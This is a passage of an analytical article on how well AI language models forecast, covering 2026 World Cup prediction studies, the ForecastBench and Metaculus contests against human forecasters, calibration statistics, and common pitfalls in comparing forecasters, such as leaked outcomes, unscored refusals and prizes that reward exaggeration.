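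Ding and colleagues suggest that the chatbots agree because they read the same web pages and the same odds. The chatbots' probabilities for the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. But Schröder and colleagues found that the distance between models' probabilities was almost the same with search (0.0043) as without it (0.0045), so shared knowledge from training seems to be enough to make the models agree. Gemini and Claude also rarely differed in their picks, although Gemini's stated reasons mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts and Claude's in all of them.

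When models make the same errors, small samples look more informative than they are. In the pick contest, the models' average accuracy was 86.5% in the round of 32 but only 8.3% in the semifinals and again in the last two matches. *WorldCup Arena* notes that accuracy fell sharply when the models had the most information about the teams. The last four matches produced 24 picks but only four outcomes, and the bookmaker's favourite failed to win any of them. If each favourite had a 45% chance of winning, all four would fail to win about 9% of the time.

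### Comparison with the betting market

No study shows that a language model beat the market. Among the four chatbots, Claude came closest, with a Brier score 0.0017 worse than the market's. In the comparison made two hours before kickoff, six of the seven models were behind the market. Gemini was ahead by 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008, so an advantage of 0.01 is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

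Matching the market is less impressive when a model has access to the odds. Explanations from models with search mentioned odds much more often than those from models without it, and the prompts in the pick contest contained the bookmaker's handicap. Those models picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

The forecasts without search are a better test of what the models had learned in training. They scored 0.535 on average about a day before the match, against 0.512 with search. Assigning each result a probability of one third scores 0.667, and the final odds scored 0.498. Without current information, the models therefore achieved more than three quarters of the final odds' improvement over equal probabilities.

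Three systems in *WorldCupArena* scored higher on its composite without search than with it, which doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of search. *WorldCupArena* gave the systems without search a prepared package of squads, recent results, news and odds, so its comparison tests whether a model finds better information than the researchers did. Schröder and colleagues gave their systems without search only basic facts about the match, and so tested whether current information helps at all.

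### Whether calibration separates the chatbots

Ding and colleagues argue that calibration distinguishes the chatbots even though their picks do not. The chatbots' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.068 to 0.116, but over 104 matches a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily score anywhere in that range by chance.

In every group of forecasts, the picks won more often than their stated probability. This is the one sign of something beyond noise, since a calibrated forecaster's errors should fall in both directions. All four chatbots looked underconfident, but they made nearly the same picks in the same matches, so this is closer to one observation than to four. The market looked underconfident too. Teams it priced at about 48% won 62% of the time, and teams it priced at about 62% won 78% of the time.

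When every group errs in the same direction, ECE equals the share of correct picks minus the average probability given to those picks. The published figures therefore reveal how confident each chatbot was:

| | Picks that were right | ECE | Average probability of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.116 | 54.8% |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.111 | 57.2% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.097 | 58.6% |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.068 | 58.6% |

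Gemini and Grok gave their picks probabilities about 4 points higher than Claude did. That difference is real, because it comes from the forecasts, not the results. Which of them was better calibrated depends on how often favourites win, and one tournament measures that with a standard error of nearly 5 points. If 55% of the picks had won, Claude would have looked almost perfectly calibrated, and Gemini and Grok overconfident by about 4 points.

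The possible error over extra time further weakens the ranking. Schröder and colleagues recorded favourites winning 63.5% of matches. At that rate, the gap between accuracy and average confidence would be about 9 percentage points for Claude, 6 for ChatGPT and 5 for both Grok and Gemini. Even Claude's gap would be less than two standard errors. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias in the averaged probabilities of their seven models.

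The probabilities therefore showed a difference between Claude and Gemini that their picks mostly hid, but the tournament was too short to tell which was right.

Ding and colleagues also asked the chatbots to judge their own forecasts after each match. When its pick was wrong, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time, compared with 36% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT called 55% of its wrong picks "partially correct". Ding and colleagues treat this as a difference in honesty about mistakes, but a forecast of 45% for one team and 30% for a draw is not simply wrong when the match is drawn. The labels make sense for picks, but a proper scoring rule would judge the probabilities more fairly.

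### What one champion can prove

Four of the studies included predictions of who would win the tournament. One of ten entrants in the bracket contest named Spain, as did three of six models in the pick contest, four of 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* and five of the 28 replies that Schröder and colleagues collected.

The choice varied between versions of the same model and between contests. In the bracket contest, GPT-5.5 Thinking named Spain and the ordinary GPT-5.5 named Brazil. In the pick contest, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort did not choose Spain. Gemini named France in the bracket contest and Spain in the pick contest.

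Suppose one model gave Spain a 20% chance of winning and another gave it 15%. Spain's victory favours the first model by only 20 to 15, or 4 to 3. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right would now give the first a 57% chance of being right.

Later tournaments would add evidence very slowly. Suppose the first model correctly gives some team a 20% chance each time, the second gives it 15%, and both divide the rest among the other teams in the same proportions. If the team wins the tournament, the evidence favours the first model by 4 to 3. If it doesn't, which happens 80% of the time, the evidence favours the second by 17 to 16. At the average rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first model would take about 330 World Cups, or more than 1,300 years.

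Scoring only the named champion hides how weak this evidence is. A model that gives Spain 17% and France 16% gets full credit, while one that gives France 17% and Spain 16% gets none. In *WorldCupArena*, GPT-5.4 had a tournament score of 73.1 and its search version 47.7, although their group tables and brackets were almost equally accurate. Nearly all of the difference came from the champion pick, because only the version without search named Spain.

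A contest with many entrants is also likely to produce a winner who seems to know more than the others. The ten entrants in the bracket contest picked Brazil, France, Argentina or Spain to win, and each team was picked at least once. If those teams had chances of 9%, 18%, 12% and 16%, there was a 55% chance that at least one entrant would be right, even if none knew more than the others.

A single match can provide stronger evidence about a model than the tournament's final winner. The market gave Spain an 89.1% chance of beating Cape Verde in the group stage, but the match ended 0–0. If one model had given the draw 8% and another 4%, the result would have favoured the first by 2 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the champion provides in the example above. *WorldCupArena* collected such probabilities, but its account of the match gives only the predicted scores, which were 4–0 from seven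 systems and 3–0 from six.

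## What standing forecasting contests show

One World Cup has too few matches to rank the leading models. Standing contests keep adding new questions on many subjects, so they can gather more evidence. Three of them collect probabilities instead of picks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, and Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena. ForecastBench and FutureEval also compare AI with skilled human forecasters.

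### How the contests choose and score questions

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval, spring 2026 | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 per round, half from forecasting platforms and half generated from databases | 297 scored questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects | 20 new events a day from the prediction market Kalshi |
| Form of answer | Probability of "yes" | Probabilities, or a distribution for a quantity | Probability of "yes" for each possible outcome |
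| Information supplied | For most entrants, the market price from ten days earlier | The question and its rules; bots do their own research | The same news summary and market prices for every model |
| Allowance for difficulty | Subtracts each question's estimated difficulty | Compares forecasters on the same question | Reports the market's score beside the models' |

ForecastBench has to adjust scores for question difficulty because its entrants answer different questions, and some sets may be easier than others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the adjustment subtracts a question's difficulty from the forecaster's ordinary Brier score. For a question from a forecasting platform, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If the market gave 80% to an event that happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster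 that gave 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, so it did better than the market. Database questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill together.

The Forecasting Research Institute then converts the average score into a "Brier Index", on which 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always saying 50%. It first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The institute accepted the correction and said the ranking was unaffected. The conversion does not change the order of the average scores.

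The contests also treat missing forecasts differently. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data and code, reports that ForecastBench fills each gap with 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. On Metaculus, a missed question earns zero points, which is also the average score of those who answered it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* adds that tournament rank depends on the sum of the scores, so a good forecaster falls behind by skipping questions. In the spring FutureEval tournament, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

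Metaculus' software rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the permitted range, so a bot's worst numeric forecasts may never count against it.

Yang and colleagues give every model the same information in order to separate forecasting from searching. They collect forecasts at several times before an event and exclude those from the last three hours, when scores depend mostly on access to breaking news.

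### A head-to-head score

To compare its bots with its professional forecasters, Metaculus uses the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. If these are b for the bots and h for the humans, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / h).

The score is 100 times the difference in log loss between the professionals and the bots, and a positive score means the bots did better. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or −13.4, if the event happens, and 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or +40.5, if it doesn't.

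If the event happened in 75 of 100 such questions, the professionals would do better on those 75, yet the average score would be +0.1, almost exactly even. Similarly, in spring 2026 the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% when the professionals gave 50%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given 49.4% in the same case.

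### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest between ten professionals and ten bots on 99 questions drawn at random from the bot tournament. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the 99 could not help a bot join the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, excluding any bot that did not answer.

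The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half, which gave them slightly fresher news, and they could not see the professionals' forecasts.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
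| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2, which gives the interval in the last row.

The bots' improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 was about four times its standard error, so luck in which questions were asked probably doesn't explain it. The further change of 0.99 points in the summer was well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.784).

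Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. In spring, nine of them finished in the top ten of a combined ranking. In summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The professionals could read one another's reasoning, so their results were not independent.

In spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions but trailed them by 2.5 points on yes/no questions. In Q2 2025, the bots had trailed by 23.2 points on numeric questions. However, there were only 27 numeric questions in spring, and Metaculus advises against giving the breakdown much weight.

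The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and bots. No AI had won it before summer 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in October 2026 in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

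A Cup has only about fifty questions, so its winner needs luck as well as skill. Its rankings also depend partly on how many questions each entrant answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus' own bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it was 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Most of the people it beat had answered too few questions to collect many points.

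### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench measures AI systems against superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting platforms.

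The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so ForecastBench cannot compare human and AI scores question by question, as FutureEval can. It has to adjust for question difficulty instead, and the institute itself warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. Its superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but in 2024 they worked largely alone and updated little. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point still limits the claim to parity with the median of individual superforecasters' one-time forecasts.

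The published index can also mislead anyone who compares different dates. In April 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI on platform questions by 80.3 to 75.8, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion formula,

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

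where C is the market's average Brier score over all the platform questions. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions joined the pool. Setting the superforecasters' August figure of 75.6 beside the best AI's April figure of 75.8 would therefore be meaningless. In August, Cassi's system had 76.6.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round and questions that ask for quantiles for fall 2026. The quantile questions would let ForecastBench test whole distributions for quantities, which its yes/no questions do not. Alexander (2026) talked to people at the institute before writing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, and still cited the July results as the evidence from ForecastBench.

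### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

A test for a difference starts by assuming there is none. A high p-value means the data fit this assumption, but they may fit a sizeable difference just as well. With only five questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable.

The spring FutureEval interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero, but it also includes a professional lead of 4 points and a bot lead of 2, so Metaculus warns readers not to mistake the result for a tie. Alexander called the spring Metaculus Cup a "statistical dead heat", but about fifty questions are too few to establish a tie.

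To show that two forecasters are about equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. One test then checks whether the data rule out that the bot trails by more than the margin, and a second checks whether they rule out that it leads by more than the margin. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

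The 90% intervals, calculated from the published figures, show how this changes the reading of the two seasons:

| Season | Average score | Approximate 90% interval | Equal within 5 points? | Equal within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.3 to 1.8 | Yes | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −5.5 to 5.0 | No | No |

The summer gap was smaller, but the evidence for equality was weaker because the scores were less precise. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, so these margins are only illustrations. A 5-point deficit corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 47.6% instead of 50%, which might be acceptable for some uses but not others.

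Showing that the teams are equal to within 2 points would take about 700 independent questions, seven times as many as the spring contest had. That many would give an 80% chance of showing this if the teams were truly equal and their scores varied as much as they did in spring.

ForecastBench's parity finding has the same weakness. On platform questions, Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055). The superforecasters' score is −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016), so Cassi leads by 0.0047. If the two scores are treated as independent, because they come from different questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a Cassi lead of 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of 0.020. The data therefore can't rule out a gap between Cassi and the superforecasters larger than the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market, which was only 0.017.

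In these contests, AI teams were clearly behind the professionals in mid-2025. By 2026, any remaining gap was too small for the contests to detect. The institute describes its own results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### Calibration in the contests

Forecasting contests give calibration much less attention than total scores. Metaculus' spring report compares entrants by scores based on log loss and does not separate calibration from resolution. The Brier Index also combines the two, so neither score shows whether the bots are as well calibrated as the human forecasters.

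Unlike the other contests, Prophet Arena lists the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE) and betting return separately in its main results. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had almost the same ECE, between 0.041 and 0.043, while their Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.194. All five main models lost money under a simple betting rule. GPT-5 did best, getting back 94 cents for each dollar staked.

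ECE doesn't indicate the direction of an error, so these figures cannot show whether the models hedged or were overconfident. The study's comparison with market prices suggested hedging but overstated its extent. OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model in the study, was almost always right when it gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, so not every model avoided extremes. All of these models date from 2025.

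FutureEval offers only anecdotal evidence on the direction of miscalibration. Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, and a common answer was to guard against overconfidence. They disagreed about whether to make the resulting forecasts more extreme by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Systems that start from different models and combine them differently may well need opposite corrections, as in earlier tests of recalibration.

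A contest could check each entrant's calibration by publishing the average probability the entrant gave to the outcomes it favoured and the share of those outcomes that occurred. Metaculus would have to publish these figures for individual bots as well as for the team, because the median of ten forecasts can be calibrated differently from the forecasts themselves.

### Market prices, short horizons and whole systems

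A good score on a question from a forecasting platform may depend heavily on the market price. The institute ran its own baseline models on the same platform questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, the typical Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

Dominus also compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Tested individually, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, which is a reason to take these results more seriously than a lead picked from 527 afterwards. The test put forecasters at a slight disadvantage because it used the market price on the day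 forecasts were due, while the price they were shown was ten days older.

GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, which suggests copying but does not prove it, because two good forecasters with the same news should often agree. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market and its explanations mentioned relying on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14.

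Copying market prices can be sensible for someone who just wants a good forecast, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market, such as whether a particular company's project will finish on time. ForecastBench's database questions and many of FutureEval's questions are more informative about how well a model forecasts in such cases, although database questions favour a program that can quickly look up past figures.

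The contests mostly cover the near future. FutureEval's spring questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May. Skill at that range may not carry over to longer ones. In Prophet Arena, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. ForecastBench (2025) can include longer-range questions, but its original design scored unresolved platform questions against the crowd's current forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd until the outcome is known.

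Most leading entrants also combine a language model with other software. Metaculus' simple bots search the news, run one prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of them, using GPT-5.1, came 18th among 173 bots in spring, behind systems that did more elaborate research and used several models. Settings also affect scores. Against Metaculus' other simple bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting.

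Combining systems helped further, but a larger team was not always better. The top spring bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A selected team of specialised systems nearly matched the professionals, which is little evidence about the calibration of one reply from an ordinary chatbot. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

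Alexander also points to conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score than the contests' usual questions because only one of the two election results can happen. If the Democrats win, the forecast of a crash after a victory can be tested, but nobody will see what would have happened after a defeat.

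## What misleads casual comparisons and how to run an honest one

Standing contests follow published rules, but most people see AI forecasts in the press, where a journalist asks a few chatbots one question and compares the answers. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to predict the 2026 World Cup* (2026) did this two days before the tournament began. Paul's test followed on 15 June. The Tom's Guide writer repeated the exercise on 9 July, with eight teams left, in *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity who will win the World Cup*.

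| | Tom's Guide, 9 June | Paul, 15 June | Tom's Guide, 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which team do you think will win the FIFA World Cup 2026 and why?" | "Who will win FIFA World Cup 2026? (maximum probability)" | Wording not given |
| Answers | Spain from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | Spain from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot | France from ChatGPT and Perplexity, Spain from Gemini |
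| Runs | Number not given, one answer shown per chatbot | Number not given, one answer shown per chatbot | Number not given, one answer shown per chatbot |
| Versions and search settings | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Conclusion | Spain or France will win | AI models give Spain a 16–17% chance | Spain or France will win |

The answers don't support conclusions this strong. Only Copilot gave the figure that Paul attributes to "AI models", and it credited the figure to betting markets and to simulations by the sports-data company Opta. Those simulations gave Spain a 16.1% chance, the highest of any team, so Spain and France together had at most 32.2%. On Opta's figures, the June conclusion that one of the two would win was about twice as likely to be wrong as right. It turned out to be right, but that is little evidence that it was justified.

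### One run, and unequal information

ChatGPT named Spain in June and France in July. The change may reflect a month of results, an update to the model, or ordinary variation between replies. One answer from each date is not enough to tell which. Suppose a chatbot rates the two teams almost equally and names Spain in 60% of runs and France in 40%. Two runs would then disagree 48% of the time, even if nothing had changed. The remedy is to ask for probabilities several times, each time in a new conversation, and to report their average and spread.

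Differences in the information chatbots use are harder to see. In the June test, Gemini cited Opta's simulations and ChatGPT cited forecasting models and bookmakers. In July, Perplexity relied on betting odds and prediction markets. If chatbots find the same favourite in the same published forecasts, their predictions are not independent. Running a chatbot with search switched off would be a different test.

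Results from separate tests are also harder to compare because the prompts, dates and search settings may differ. GMA Network's *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 FIFA World Cup tips* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that ChatGPT and Claude favoured Spain, the French company Mistral's Le Chat favoured France, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen favoured Argentina. France was also the second favourite in several of these tests, so one of those differences, rather than national bias, could have tipped Le Chat's choice.

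An evaluator should send the same prompt to every model within a few hours and give each one either the same file of information or the same search rules. The evaluator should also record the exact model version and settings, since a product name such as "ChatGPT" can cover several models.

### Unclear resolution terms

"Will Spain beat Argentina?" had two defensible answers, because Spain won the final only in extra time. A question needs a resolution rule that specifies the source, the deadline and how to handle awkward cases such as extra time, postponement or a revised official figure.

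Mistakes in deciding outcomes also distort scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decided how questions had turned out. They show that such errors make honest reporting suboptimal under log loss. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a share η of the outcomes is recorded wrongly at random. A forecaster that knows every true probability would improve its expected score by raising its lowest forecasts to

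2η / (1 + 2η)

and lowering its highest ones to match. With 2% of outcomes wrong, it should never go below 3.8% or above 96.2%. Two people who resolve the questions separately, without seeing the forecasts, can catch many of these errors.

### Questions chosen after the result

China Daily's *World Cup predictions become new battleground for AI* (2026) used Brazil's 1–1 group-stage draw with Morocco to illustrate the limits of AI, because the major models had picked Brazil. The day after the final, 김 (2026) published a column headlined *제미나이는 왜 '아르헨티나 승리' 잘못 예측했나* ("Why did Gemini wrongly predict an 'Argentina win'?"). A failed pick makes a better story than a favourite that wins as expected, so a collection of such stories will make almost any forecaster look poor. The remedy is to fix the list of questions in advance and report the results for all of them.

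Researchers can make a subtler version of this mistake by writing questions from later news reports, which mostly describe things that happened. To test how much the wording alone reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions that other researchers had generated from daily news, without giving it any articles. It answered up to 80% of later four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model predated the events, so it had probably learned clues in the questions themselves. On yes/no questions from Metaculus, which people had written before the outcomes, the same method got only 55% right.

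### Missing answers

El Plural's *¿Quién ganará el Mundial 2026?* (2026) asked six AI tools who would win the World Cup, and not all of them would name a champion. Leaving refusals out of the score can favour a model that avoids hard questions. Suppose a test has five questions with a 90% chance of "yes" and five with a 50% chance. A model that gives the right probability every time has an expected Brier score of 0.17 if it answers all ten and 0.09 if it answers only the easy five.

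An evaluator should decide beforehand how to score missing answers. One reasonable rule is to repeat the request once and, if the model still doesn't answer, assign equal probabilities to all the options. The report should give the number of missing answers for each model and include a second comparison that uses only the questions both models answered.

### Leaked outcomes

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on past questions and try to hide what happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers leak anyway.

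A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a forecasting question from the fact that the answer is already known. For example, if a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way without forecasting. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the test date.

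Search tools can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. They got a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of correctly dated pages can also reveal later events, because it comes from today's search engine. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using a simple word-matching search on a saved collection of pages from the right period avoids both problems but may find less useful material.

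A model's stated knowledge cutoff is not a safe boundary either. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no known meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues caution that the date could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer boundary than its cutoff, provided its maker does not later change the model or its hidden instructions. Asking about events still in the future is safer than relying on either date.

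### No baseline, and points for entertainment

Lenovo and the video service Migu ran a contest between 12 Chinese AI systems and members of the public. After 100 World Cup matches, the AI systems had got 788 of 1,200 picks right, or 65.7%, while human users averaged 58.9%, according to 刘 (2026) in *12个国产AI猜了100场球*, written for the business outlet Yicai.

The average user is a weak baseline. In the World Cup studies, picking the bookmakers' favourite was right in about 64% to 68% of matches, depending on which odds the researchers used and how they recorded the results. The Chinese systems may therefore have done no better than someone who looked up the favourite. An honest comparison scores the model on the same questions as a market baseline, where a market exists, and a simple baseline such as equal probabilities or past frequencies.

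Early in the contest, the AI systems trailed the users 43.8% to 54.4%. The article attributes their recovery partly to the information that built up during the tournament. But 21 correct picks out of 48 would give 43.8%, so the early deficit may have come from only four matches.

The contest also produced several leaders, depending on the measure. Tencent's Hunyuan named the most teams that reached the round of 32, Alibaba's Qwen had the longest run of correct picks, and China Mobile's Jiutian had the most overall. Nine systems got all four quarterfinals right. Only one to three matches separated the leading group. Companies have a reason to like this format. Guo Tao, an AI specialist, told China Daily that AI firms were looking for new ways to stand out as their products became harder to tell apart. Moonshot AI, for example, offered a trillion-token prize pool to users of its Kimi chatbot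 who predicted winners correctly.

Points and streaks are fine for entertainment, but an evaluator comparing forecasting skill should name one strictly proper score in advance as the main result and report everything else as secondary.

### Prizes for first place reward exaggeration

Even a strictly proper score can reward dishonest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the ones they believe.

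*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why a forecaster competing for a prize might exaggerate. Two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the one who says 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected score but quadruples her chance of the prize.

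Real contestants do this, including Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. They propose a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With two forecasters and one question, the first forecaster's chance of winning is

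1/2 + (second forecaster's Brier score − first forecaster's Brier score) / 2.

In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Honesty improves her chances, but the lottery is still close to a coin toss. For many questions, the proposal is to run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This keeps forecasters honest if they regard the questions as unrelated, and the best forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. A forecaster whose Brier score is better by 0.01 on average would need about 7,000 questions to have an 80% chance of the prize. An organiser who can pay everyone according to their own score, with no bonus for rank, does not need a lottery.

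Exaggeration is even more tempting when events share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a long series of events that all depend on one hidden coin toss. Each event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. A forecaster who can't see the coin should give every event a 50% chance.

| Forecast for every event | Log loss if heads | Log loss if tails | Average |
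|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average, but over a long enough series one of the other two will almost certainly beat it. A presidential election could have the same effect as the coin in a set of questions about the following year's politics.

Paleka and colleagues found it unclear whether current language models make such bets, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent from one question to the next. But even if no one intends a bet, the top model on a leaderboard of many models with different leanings may be there because its leaning happened to match that year's events. Testing over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each, would expose a lucky leaning, because the same election would not decide the results in every period.

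### The winner is often not the best forecaster

Luck matters even when everyone is honest and the questions are unrelated. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In head-to-head comparisons, a perfect forecaster beat one with a typical error of 10 points 87% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

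Less accurate forecasters can win a contest by luck. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a total Brier score of 25. One who says 40% or 60% at random has a worse expected score of 26, but with a standard deviation of 1, and beats the first forecaster about one time in seven. With 20 such contestants, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 95%. The best forecasters give nearly identical answers and so get nearly identical scores, while the scores of the many less accurate ones vary more, and some beat the best by chance.

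The result depends on who is competing. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than he thought most people would expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which he considered unrealistic. Leading language models make very similar forecasts, so luck matters less in a comparison of a few models than in a contest among 300 independent contestants. The paradox is more relevant to open contests with hundreds of entrants.

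刘 reports that a tiler from Chongqing in the Chinese contest named 31 of the 32 teams that reached the first knockout round, while the best AI system named 29. The article presents this as a triumph for human forecasters, but the contest had attracted more than 25 million users, according to 凤凰网科技's *12大AI集体预测世界杯* (2026). If one million people had filled in the list, each with a one-in-a-million chance of getting at least 31, there would have been a 63% chance that someone did. Comparing the best of a huge crowd with the best of 12 systems mostly reflects the size of the crowd.

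To find out whether a contest's winner is really better, an evaluator should test it again on new questions. If that is impossible, the report should give the number of entrants and an interval for the winner's lead.

### The forecaster's dilemma

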